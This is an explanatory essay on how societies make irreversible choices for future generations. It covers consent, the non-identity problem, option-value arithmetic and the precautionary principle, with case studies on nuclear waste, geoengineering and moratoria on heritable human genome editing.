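# How societies have made irreversible choices for future generations, and what this implies for advanced AI

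## Irreversible choices, legitimacy and the consent of people not yet born

An irreversible choice is one that later people cannot undo, or would find so hard to undo that they are unlikely to do it. Some of these choices mainly affect people not yet born. Examples include burying nuclear waste, putting part of a constitution beyond amendment, and changing human DNA in a way that children inherit. Decisions about advanced AI, meaning AI able to match or exceed human experts across most important work, may also be choices of this kind, which is a reason to study how societies have handled the earlier ones.

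Düvel and Schmidt (2026) point out that lawmakers in liberal democracies typically represent the people who can vote now. Someone harmed two centuries from now has no vote, no money and no means of challenging decisions made today. They argue that such people will nonetheless have basic rights, and that these rights limit how far the living may govern in their own interest. The resulting duty holds only where the state has a feasible and proportionate way to protect those rights.

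### Three kinds of irreversibility

Taken literally, the word "irreversible" covers everything, because time runs one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) uses the examples of an afternoon of tennis and a five-year delay to an oil project, both irreversible in this sense, to show that the idea needs a narrower meaning. One way to narrow it is to ask what prevents people from undoing the choice.

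Irreversibility is physical when nobody can restore the earlier state, whatever they spend. The usual example is the extinction of a species. Irreversibility is economic when the means exist but cost more than later people are likely to pay. Nuclear waste in a deep geological repository, a set of tunnels hundreds of metres down in stable rock, comes close to this. Kermisch (2015) notes in *Specifying the Concept of Future Generations* that retrieval is always a question of means, since engineers could in principle mine the waste out again even after closure. Irreversibility is political when people have the means and the money but lack the power, or when rules or opponents block them. For example, deleting an eternity clause, a constitutional provision that no lawful amendment may change, would cost almost nothing, but a later majority has no lawful way to do it.

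Most real cases mix these obstacles. *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017), a study of nuclear power in India, France and the United States, sets two conditions for calling a technology reversible. People must be able to stop its further development and use, and they must be able to undo its unwanted results, which may be material, institutional or symbolic. A country can meet the first condition by closing every reactor and still fail the second because the waste remains. Bergen concludes that reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on the technology and its setting. Solar geoengineering, which means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, is physically easy to stop because particles put into the stratosphere fall out within a year or two. However, a sudden stop after large-scale use would cause fast warming, which scientists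 call termination shock.

Whether later people can reverse a choice also depends on what they know. Kermisch separates "close" future generations, who still know that nuclear waste exists and where it lies, from "remote" ones, who have lost that memory. High-level waste stays harmful for between 100,000 and a million years, but the French nuclear safety authority expects the memory of a repository to last only about 500 years and assumes that people may lose it after that. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Because only people able to use an option can benefit from it, a design that makes retrieval easy gives a choice to people in the next few centuries, but not to people who do not know that there is anything to retrieve.

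### What makes a decision legitimate

Legitimacy is what gives people bound by a decision reason to accept it even if they disagree with it. People claim legitimacy on several grounds, and a decision can meet some without meeting others.

A decision can be considered legitimate on three grounds. The first is procedure, meaning that the right body decided in the right way. For John Locke, a state's authority depended on individuals' consent to hand over their own. The second is outcome. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified if people who follow its directives do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than they would by relying on their own judgment. The third is public acceptance. The sociologist Max Weber treated a regime as legitimate when its subjects believe that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) classes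 this as a descriptive rather than a normative use of the word. The distinction matters because people may accept a bad decision out of habit or ignorance, or reject a fair one.

The plan for a repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, shows how far the three can diverge. In 2002 the United States Congress approved the site over Nevada's formal objection, as federal law allowed, but the public did not accept the result. While the site was still a proposal, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette described strong public opposition and an "iron triangle" of industry, government and contractors that left little room for citizens' consent to risk. The outcome is unknown because the federal government dropped the project around 2010 without burying any waste there.

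People not yet born are in a worse position, because they have no part in the procedure and a survey can measure acceptance only among the living. The legitimacy of a choice made for them therefore depends mostly on its outcome, which is what decision-makers know least about when the effects last for centuries.

### Actual, hypothetical and proxy consent

Consent might seem to avoid this problem. Actual consent is people's own agreement, hypothetical consent is agreement they would reasonably give, and proxy consent is agreement someone else gives on their behalf.

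People not yet born cannot give actual consent to a choice when it is made, and if the choice is irreversible, any consent they give later comes too late to count. Locke allowed consent to be tacit and required it of people who join an existing state as well as of its founders, so descendants might ratify a choice when they grow up under it. But that works only if refusing would make a difference. A woman who grows up above a sealed waste repository can object to it, but the waste will stay where it is.

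The best-known form of hypothetical consent comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. To include future generations, he added that the choosers know they are contemporaries but not which generation they belong to. Each would then want every generation to save as much as they would want earlier generations to have saved. Palombella (2023), in *Irreversible Choices and Future Generations' Rights*, concludes from this that people should not count for less because they are born later. But someone alive today has to work out what the imagined choosers would say, and may attribute their own preferences to them. For this reason, Palombella limits the claim to people's most essential interests and warns against paternalism, or imposing our idea of a good life on descendants who may not share it. We can fairly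 safely presume that people would refuse to have their groundwater poisoned, but it is much harder to presume that they would agree to a particular constitution or a particular change in their genes.

Proxy consent is familiar from medicine, where parents agree to treatment for a child, and some countries have created public bodies to represent people not yet born. In *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity*, Shrader-Frechette (2000) argues that many discussions of nuclear waste wrongly set the welfare of present people against that of future people because they overlook both the conditions for proxy consent and the practices that could reduce the conflict. A guardian should act in the ward's interest and should not profit from the arrangement, yet a generation that uses the electricity and then agrees to the waste on behalf of its descendants has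 an obvious conflict of interest. A child can also grow up and hold a guardian to account, whereas the people who made decisions about nuclear waste will be long dead by the time someone born in 2300 could question them.

### The non-identity problem

The argument so far has assumed that a choice may wrong definite future people. But present decisions also determine whether future people exist, how many there are and who they are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains. This creates what philosophers call the non-identity problem.

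In 1983 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared two cases in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. If he had done his job, the same people would have been born and would not have been harmed. In the second, a community chooses between two energy policies, both safe for at least two centuries. The Risky Policy gives a somewhat higher standard of living but carries dangers for the further future. In Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), this policy buries nuclear waste in places with no risk of an earthquake for the next few centuries. The community chooses the Risky Policy, and long afterwards a catastrophe kills thousands.

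It is hard to say whom the community wronged by choosing the Risky Policy. A person's identity depends on when their parents conceived them, since even a month later a different egg and sperm would have joined. A policy that changes living standards also changes whom people marry and when they have children. Parfit gives the example of the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. These effects spread, and after two centuries probably nobody alive would have existed under the Safe Policy. If the victims' lives are still worth living, the Risky Policy was not worse for them, because without it they would never have existed. Anyone who thinks that a wrong must have a victim then has to conclude that the policy wronged nobody.

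Parfit denies that wrongs require victims. He imagines two medical programmes, each of which would let 1,000 couples a year have a healthy child instead of one with a handicap. One programme treats women during pregnancy, so the same child is born healthy. The other advises women to postpone conception for two months, so a different child is born. Parfit judges the two equally worthwhile. He infers that, if the same number of people would live either way, an outcome is bad if the people in it are worse off than those who could have lived instead. He concedes that this principle is unfamiliar and that he has no adequate reply to someone who rejects it.

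The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* surveys replies to the problem. A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that choices like the Risky Policy are not wrong. This position is consistent, but it would excuse a great deal, since almost any large policy changes who is born. Impersonal theories do not require a wrong to have a victim, and instead compare how well people fare, whoever they are. The simplest version adds up all wellbeing, so it can favour a vast population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one that flourishes, a conclusion Parfit found repugnant.

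Rights theorists agree that a wrong must have a victim but deny that the victim must end up worse off. For example, an airline that refuses a passenger because of his race violates his right even if the plane then crashes and the refusal saves his life. Critics reply that people who are glad to be alive might be presumed to waive the right. Elizabeth Harman and others argue instead that causing someone pain, disease or early death is a harm whatever the alternative would have been. They then have to explain why a surgeon who cuts open a patient's chest to repair the heart has done nothing wrong.

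For a policymaker, these replies differ less in practice than in theory, because all except Boonin's allow an objection to the Risky Policy. The puzzle does undermine one simple use of hypothetical consent, which is to ask whether future people would have agreed to a policy. People who owe their existence to a policy have some reason to be glad of it, so they would agree to nearly anything that leaves their lives worth living. The question is useful only if the people asked do not know which policy produced them, as Rawls's choosers do not know their generation. The puzzle also does not affect every case equally. An embryo is arguably the same individual with or without an edit to its DNA, so a botched edit harms that child in the ordinary way.

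### Four cases

Governments have moved furthest towards a permanent act with nuclear waste. Finland leads with its repository at Onkalo, and the Swedish government approved one at Forsmark in 2022. Progress elsewhere has been slow. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch public institute that studies technology and society, reports that proposed sites in many European countries have met strong resistance since the 1970s.

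Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change can pass to descendants. Most countries with a rule on this forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

No government has tried to cool the planet on a large scale with solar geoengineering. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, adopted a non-binding decision against climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, with an exception for small-scale research. Even research has met resistance, and Harvard University gave up a planned balloon experiment in 2024 without releasing any particles.

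Constitutional entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. Societies have often done this deliberately, despite Thomas Jefferson's objection that one generation has no right to bind the next. Germany's Basic Law of 1949, for instance, forbids amendments to its principles of human dignity, democracy and federalism.

Societies have mostly held off in two of the four cases and have hesitated for decades in a third, so the record contains more refusals and delays than irreversible acts. This limits what anyone can learn from it. A ban that has lasted ten years may still lapse, and its survival is little evidence of how well the same institutions would manage a commitment they could not take back. Holding off can also do harm. Sunstein's example is climate change, where waiting to learn more may itself allow damage that is irreversible or very expensive to reverse.

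Four questions help compare such different decisions. The first is who decided, and by what right. The second is who could refuse, and whether a refusal would have stopped anything. Nevada could object to Yucca Mountain, for example, but Congress could overrule it. The third is what the decision-makers knew at the time. Parfit argues that blame should depend on the effects people could predict, so a drunk driver whose victim loses a leg is no less to blame if the injury saves the victim from conscription and death in a war. The fourth is how the decision could still be reversed, by whom and for how long. The answer has to cover both of Bergen's conditions, stopping the activity and undoing its results, as well as whether the people who might want to reverse the decision would still know how.

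## Judging how hard a choice would be to undo and what waiting costs

Someone facing an irreversible choice can often delay it to learn more. Whether delay is wise depends on how much they would learn, how soon, and what happens to other people in the meantime. In the 1970s, economists worked out a way to weigh these things.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, used the choice between preserving a virgin redwood forest and opening it to clear-cut logging to show a gap in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An analyst would normally add up each option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and recommend the option with the higher expected value. But this treats the choice as now or never. A preserved forest can still be logged later, but logging rules out preservation, so people can use what they learn about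 the forest only if they still have it. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. It is the basis of option value, which economists sometimes call quasi-option value to distinguish it from related terms.

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a simple example. A government can wait one period to find out how valuable a forest is before deciding whether to turn it into farmland. Converting the forest is worth 140 in either case, while preserving it is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Waiting lets the government preserve the forest in the first case and convert it in the second, whereas deciding today means choosing without knowing which case it is in.

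Comparing expected values while ignoring the prospect of learning therefore understates the case for preservation and favours acting too soon. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) proves this for the redwood type of problem. It also points out that Arrow and Fisher wanted the lost option counted among the costs of an irreversible act, not a ban on such acts. Fisher later named three conditions for the extra value, which Sunstein quotes: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible.

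### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a project with a 0.6 probability of gaining 100 and a 0.4 probability of losing 120. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12, so the project is worth doing on expected value alone. Now suppose the government can wait, at a cost of 10, and learn for certain whether the project would succeed. It will then go ahead only if the answer is yes, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. Waiting is worth more, even though the project's prospects are the same, because it removes the 40% chance of losing 120.

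Evidence is rarely that good. Suppose it is only 70% accurate, so that three in ten bad projects look good and three in ten good ones look bad. If the government acts only on favourable evidence, it carries out a good project with probability 0.42 and a bad one with probability 0.12. The expected value is 42 − 14.4 = 27.6, or 17.6 after subtracting the cost of delay. Waiting is still better than acting now, but only if delay costs less than 15.6, compared with 48 under certain knowledge. Below about 56% accuracy the evidence is worth nothing, because the project would still look worthwhile after an unfavourable result and the government would go ahead anyway.

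If each year of delay means a loss of 10, these limits imply that it is worth waiting four years but not five for certain knowledge, and one year but not two for the 70% evidence. "More research is needed" is therefore an incomplete argument for delay without an estimate of how reliable the research will be and when it will arrive.

Finally, suppose the project itself changes so that people can reverse a bad outcome for a total loss of 20. Acting now is then worth 60 − 8 = 52 and beats waiting, even though waiting would reveal the truth. Making a choice easier to undo can therefore be an alternative to delay, which is one reason to design a waste repository so that people can retrieve the waste. The loss of 20 has to include the damage done before anyone notices, the cost of undoing it and any harm from the reversal itself, such as termination shock in solar geoengineering.

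It also assumes that later people will carry out the reversal. If failure would leave the loss at 120, acting now is better than waiting only if they are more than 95% likely to succeed. A choice that is easy to undo in principle can easily fail this test if the people who profit from it can block a change.

Few researchers have measured option value in real decisions, and their results vary. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a study published in 2008, Corrigan and colleagues surveyed a small sample of 158 people about improving the water of Clear Lake, Iowa. They valued being able to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

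### Where the calculation fails

Keeping options open when you expect to learn more is safe advice for all-or-nothing choices like the one above. But many choices are about how much to do, and the economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning can favour the less flexible option in such cases. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) goes through his example of someone who spreads their wealth over three periods. Money saved in the first period earns a known return. Money saved in the second earns an uncertain return, but the saver learns something about it before deciding how much to save then. Saving more at the start is the flexible choice, because people can spend their savings later but cannot save what they have already spent.

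A saver who does not mind lean periods followed by rich ones will save more at the start, to have money ready if the return turns out to be high. A saver who wants steady consumption will save less. This second saver expects to be better off in the later periods, because learning about the return will help them divide their money between those periods, so they spend more now to keep their consumption even.

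Narain and colleagues reply that this case is special. Analysts usually add up benefits over time, and the prospect of learning then still favours flexibility. But the case may be less unusual when the choice affects several generations, because anyone who follows Rawls in considering how each generation fares, and not only the total, has something in common with the second saver. Narain and colleagues also show that it can be hard to tell which option is the flexible one. A firm that must buy its machines now and hire workers later is more flexible with few machines if workers can replace them, and with many if they cannot.

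Another difficulty is that the probabilities may be unknown, though sometimes this does little harm. If waiting costs 10 and reveals the truth, it beats both acting now and never acting as long as the chance of success is between 10% and about 92%. With evidence that is right only 70% of the time, that range shrinks to between about 43% and 65%. An adviser who knows only that the chance of success is between 30% and 80% can therefore recommend waiting in the first case but has no clear answer in the second.

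Philosophers and economists have proposed rules that need no probabilities, but these rules can lead to different choices. One rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. In the first version of the example, that option is never acting, which risks nothing, while waiting risks 10 and acting risks 120. Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option that could fall least short of the best choice in hindsight. That option is waiting, which never falls more than 10 short, while never acting could fall 100 short.

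According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin only when decision-makers cannot judge the likelihoods, care little about gains beyond the minimum they can guarantee, and face a realistic prospect of an unacceptable result if they choose otherwise. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision so easy that most other rules would give the same answer, and that real policy involves harder trade-offs. The condition about gains fails for any technology that might cure a common disease.

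People can learn some things only by acting. If they learn nothing by waiting, then waiting is worth only 2 in the example, the original 12 minus the 10 lost to delay. Fisher and Hanemann discuss oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much is there. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development, but argue that the main uncertainty is more often about environmental damage, which scientists can study separately, for instance by testing a forest's plants for medicinal use.

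How large a trial must be to reveal the truth also matters. If a tenth of full scale were enough, and losses shrank in proportion, the trial's largest possible loss would be 12. If only full-scale use would reveal the truth, running the trial would mean making the irreversible choice.

Finally, the calculation measures every loss on the same scale. Sunstein argues that when people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they mean partly that the species was unique and that no amount of money could make up for its loss. Governments can use option value to justify being careful with such things, but not to work out what they are worth.

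### Delay is also irreversible

People may die during a delay, and a better decision later does nothing for them. The example left this out when it counted delay as a loss of 10. For the people who suffer in the meantime, delay is as irreversible as anything it was meant to prevent. Critics of slowing down AI make the same point about people who could die waiting for cures it might bring.

Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, is a much-debated case. In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman use an option-value model to conclude that misguided regulation of the crop has caused the loss of millions of healthy life years and billions of dollars. The estimate depends on how many people would have eaten the rice and how much it would have helped them, but even a fraction of that loss would be serious.

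Precautions can also kill in less obvious ways. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear power stations all stopped operating and fossil fuels replaced them, which raised electricity prices. People used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that these extra deaths outnumbered those from the accident. Judging the shutdown also requires knowing how many deaths it prevented by making another accident less likely, which is much harder to estimate.

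The arithmetic already allows for all this, since if enough people would die during the delay, the loss from waiting rises above 48 and acting now becomes the better choice. But it leaves out who bears the loss. Those who suffer from delay are mostly alive and can complain, while those who would suffer from a mistaken irreversible act may not be born yet.

Defenders of delay also argue that waiting needlessly is a less serious mistake than wrongly taking an irreversible step, because a government can usually end a delay later but cannot undo the step. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, compares taking precautions against climate catastrophe that turn out to be unnecessary with suffering a catastrophe because nobody took them. Unnecessary precautions waste money that could have done good elsewhere, while a catastrophe could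 leave later generations struggling to survive in conditions that the people who chose for them would never have accepted. This argument is persuasive where delay mainly costs money. It is much weaker where delay leads to deaths, and it fails if the chance to act will disappear.

OECD guidance on precaution allows officials to wait if they keep monitoring and reassessing the danger, but not if they simply wait to see what happens. Sometimes acting keeps options open. The American judge Richard Posner has described modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions as buying an option to slow warming later at a lower cost. But money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, so, as Sunstein notes, both acting and waiting involve irreversible losses, and the right choice depends on how large and how likely each loss is.

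### Can precaution condemn every option?

Many governments have adopted some form of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further. They wanted precautions even where cause and effect are not fully established, and they wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof.

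Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that the strongest versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all". These versions require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. But both regulation and inaction create risks, so a strong principle applied consistently forbids everything. A government worried about radiation would have to close its nuclear plants, and the same principle would also forbid the coal plants that replace them. Sunstein regards the weak versions as coherent but trivial, since everyone already agrees that regulation shouldn't require certainty of harm.

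The second charge is easier to answer. Regulators long disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved it caused lung disease. By the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Officials do use uncertainty as an excuse for not acting, so a principle that rules this out has some content.

In response to the first charge, some defenders propose counting only threats above a fixed level of evidence. Steel answers that a precaution may itself pose such a threat, which brings the contradiction back. He instead proposes two tests. The standard used to justify a precaution must not also rule out that precaution, and among the precautions that pass, the one with fewer drawbacks is better. Suppose someone wants to ban a technology because it might possibly cause irreversible harm. If the ban might possibly do so too, they need a stricter standard that rules out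 the technology but not the ban, such as requiring some scientific evidence of harm. This removes the contradiction, but if the evidence of irreversible harm is about equally good on both sides, no standard will separate them, and the principle gives no guidance.

A precaution may also endanger different people from those it protects. In *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, Doorn (2025) discusses a proposal to build two giant dams, one between France and England and the other between Scotland and Norway. The dams would turn the North Sea into a lake and protect over 25 million people from rising seas. In a 2020 assessment, Groeskamp and Kjellsson suggested that the dams could be cheaper over the next one or two centuries than each country defending its own coast, but they left out the effects on marine life, livelihoods and rainfall.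 Doorn argues that justice to later generations means preserving the resources they need to make their own choices, which may limit how far people alive today can go to protect themselves.

### Questions to answer in writing

American law already asks federal agencies to describe "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve, and courts insist that they do so before making the commitment. For any irreversible choice, an assessor should go further and answer these questions in writing:

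1. What would it cost to undo the choice, counting the harm done before and during the reversal? Who would have to do it, and how likely are they to succeed?
2. Which finding would change the decision? If none would, delay gains nothing.
3. Will that finding come from separate research or only from acting? If only from acting, what is the smallest trial that would produce it?
4. How reliable will the evidence be, and by what date?
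5. What does each year of delay cost, who bears it, and which of those losses are permanent? Could the chance to act disappear?
6. Over what range of probabilities does the recommendation hold?
7. Would the standard used against the proposal also rule out the alternative, and does the alternative move risks onto people not yet born?
8. On what date, or after what event, must someone look at the decision again, and who is responsible for doing so?

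## Banning a practice until conditions are met: heritable changes to human embryos

A moratorium is a ban meant to last until a date passes or stated conditions are met. It suits choices where waiting is likely to bring better evidence, but somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Scientists have argued about moratoria on heritable genome editing since 2015, mostly without settling who should decide. Britain did settle this for a related technique, mitochondrial donation, and has lifted its ban on it.

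### What an edit does and how it goes wrong

Every cell in a person's body descends from one fertilised egg and inherits a copy of its DNA. A change to the egg's DNA can therefore spread throughout the body, including to the person's own eggs or sperm, and pass to their children. Gene therapies now in use avoid this by editing only somatic cells, such as blood or liver cells, which play no part in reproduction.

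CRISPR-Cas9, the best-known editing tool, finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the break, and scientists try to steer the repair by supplying a template. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the tool may cut in the wrong place, or the cell may delete DNA, insert the wrong code or fail to use the template. Embryos are especially bad at these repairs. Zimmer (2026) reports that when Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried to correct a gene called EYS, the repair failed in about half of the embryos, and some lost the entire chromosome that carries the gene. Base editing, which David Liu of Harvard and colleagues introduced in 2016, is gentler, nicking one strand and changing a single letter of the code.

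Even a tool that always changed the right DNA letter might not change it in every cell. Embryos whose cells differ in this way, called mosaics, are hard to detect because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a fifth of an embryo's cells carry a harmful error and an embryologist tests five at random, all five will look normal about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real tests are even less informative because the cells come from the outer layer, which forms the placenta, rather than from the inner cells that form the fetus.

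### Undoing an edit in descendants

Nobody can remove an edit from every cell of a child born with it, but the child's descendants could be born without it. A parent with one edited copy of a gene has a one-in-two chance of passing it to each child, so a couple could use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test the embryos and choose one without the edit. A parent with two edited copies passes one to every child, so embryo selection could remove the edit only from the grandchildren onwards. The alternative is to edit the gene back, which carries all the risks of the first edit.

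A single edit may also die out by itself. If it is harmless and each carrier passes it to one child on average, with random variation, a standard population genetics model gives a 37% chance that it is gone after one generation and 73% after five. But nobody could tell in advance which edits would last, and more would survive if clinics edited more children.

Embryo selection can stop a harmful edit from being passed on only if descendants know about the edit and are willing to have children through IVF. A government could guarantee the edit's removal only by controlling how people reproduce, which few would accept. The edit is physically irreversible for the first child, but in later generations the main obstacles to removing it are lack of knowledge and political opposition.

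### From Asilomar to the first edited children

The model for these moratoria dates from July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create bacteria with new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses. The pause was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could prevent such bacteria from spreading.

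In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to continue holding off on the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded, and it later loosened them as researchers learned that the risks were smaller than feared.

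Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. It was easier to keep than a pause on embryo editing would be today, because it lasted only seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public funders. The organisers also left the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so participants had to agree only about safety. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause.

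Embryo editing raised the questions that Asilomar had left out. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported the first use of CRISPR on human embryos, choosing embryos that could not develop into babies. That December, American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad societal consensus that the particular use was appropriate. The organisers supported further research, avoided the word "moratorium" and did not assign anyone to decide when the conditions were met. In 2017 the US National Academies published criteria for permissible trials, including a serious disease and no reasonable alternative, but did not require societal consensus first.

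He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, cited the 2017 report to support his own project. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable the gene CCR5 in their embryos, because HIV uses the protein it encodes to enter cells. The children did not need this, since clinics can wash sperm to keep a father's infection from reaching the embryo. The editing also went poorly. His data indicated that it had changed both copies of the gene in one twin but only one copy in the other, that neither twin had the natural variant known to protect against HIV, and that it had probably produced mosaics, whose cells do not all carry the same edits. Another woman gave birth to a third edited child in 2019.

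That December a court found that he had forged ethics papers, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos but no law that made it a crime, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China made implanting such embryos a specific crime in 2021. Since his release he has vowed to resume work on gene-edited babies, according to Stein (2025).

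### The calls for a moratorium

*Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, March 2019) proposed a plan for governments. Its 18 authors included Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who helped develop CRISPR, and Berg, who had made his first appeal 45 years earlier.

Under the plan, no country would allow any pregnancy with an edited embryo for a fixed period. The authors suggested that five years "might be appropriate", as MIT Technology Review reported. After that, a country could permit a specific use if it first did three things:

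- gave public notice and consulted other countries for a defined time
- determined through a transparent evaluation that the use was justified
- established that there was broad societal consensus for the use within that country.

The plan did not cover laboratory research or the editing of somatic cells. Countries would commit voluntarily, as Progress Educational Trust's *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* notes, and each would keep the right to decide for itself. A government that wanted to go ahead would therefore also judge whether it had met the conditions. The plan set no maximum error rate for editing.

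The US National Institutes of Health backed the call, but other scientists did not. Cohen (2019), in *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists*, reports that Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, co-signed another letter in the same issue of *Nature* that described the academies' plans without mentioning a moratorium. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize with Charpentier for CRISPR, preferred strict regulation, objecting that a moratorium would have no definite end and offer no path to responsible use. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar and chaired the 2015 summit, also opposed hard rules.

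Doudna's objection applies better to an open-ended ban than to this plan, which had a fixed first period and a way to end the ban. The plan's weakness was that no government adopted it, so no ban under it was in force when the five years ended in March 2024.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable embryo editing. They reaffirmed the call in November 2025, after reports about a company called Preventive. The three organisations represent scientists and companies that develop gene therapies for patients, so their members have a commercial reason to fear a scandal over edited babies, though the technical evidence supports their worries about safety. A ten-year term prevents a ban from continuing unnoticed, but it may not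 match the evidence, since editing might become safe in six years or still be dangerous in fifteen.

### Which rules have legal force

None of these statements is legally binding, and the laws that are binding are mostly older. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty of 1997, allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of descendants. About 30 countries have ratified it, but Britain and Germany have not signed. The treaty states no conditions for ending the ban, so the parties would have to amend the treaty to lift it. Enforcement is up to each country.

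Many countries also have their own rules. Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none expressly permitted it. In Germany the penalty is up to five years in prison.

The United States blocks clinical trials of heritable embryo changes through a budget rule. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a condition, called a rider, to the yearly funding of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear clinical trials of new treatments. The rider forbids the agency to spend money considering any trial that would involve a heritably modified embryo, and the agency must treat such an application as if it had never arrived. This works as a ban for as long as Congress renews the rider. Privately funded laboratory research remains legal, although another rider bars federal funding for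 research that destroys embryos.

Patent licences also restrict heritable editing. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses base editing and prime editing, a newer and more flexible method. It told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use to modify the human germline, meaning eggs, sperm and embryos. This restriction will end when the patents expire, whether or not such editing is safe by then.

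### What the 2026 experiments found

Chinese researchers had already tried base editing on discarded human embryos in 2017 (Li, Liu and colleagues, *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos*). Those embryos had an extra set of chromosomes and could not have developed normally. In June 2026 Egli's group reported a much closer test of safety, the first condition from 2015, using normally fertilised single-cell embryos.

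In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an editor that changes the letter A to G at two places in the genome. One edit disables PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol. The other changes HBG1 and HBG2 so that the body keeps making a fetal form of haemoglobin, which eases sickle cell disease. The researchers injected the editor, let the embryos divide and sequenced individual cells. They chose these genes because other scientists had already tested the edits in somatic cells. The researchers did not propose either edit for use in children.

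Among 77 cells from 13 embryos that received the editor as a protein, 61% had both copies of PCSK9 edited, 23% had one and 16% had neither. Seven of the nine embryos whose cells the researchers could compare were mosaics. About a third of the embryos given the protein reached the later stages of development before implantation. When they supplied the editor as messenger RNA, which cells use to make the protein, none of the 19 embryos got past the first few divisions.

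Unintended edits depended heavily on the guide, the short RNA molecule that leads the editor to its target. With the guide for HBG1 and HBG2, the researchers found edits at 11 of 14 suspect sites elsewhere in the genome. At the worst site, about 37% of the DNA sequences they read had changed. With the PCSK9 guide, they found edits at only one of more than 120 suspect sites, and under 1% of the sequences there had changed. A safety finding for one edit is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same editor.

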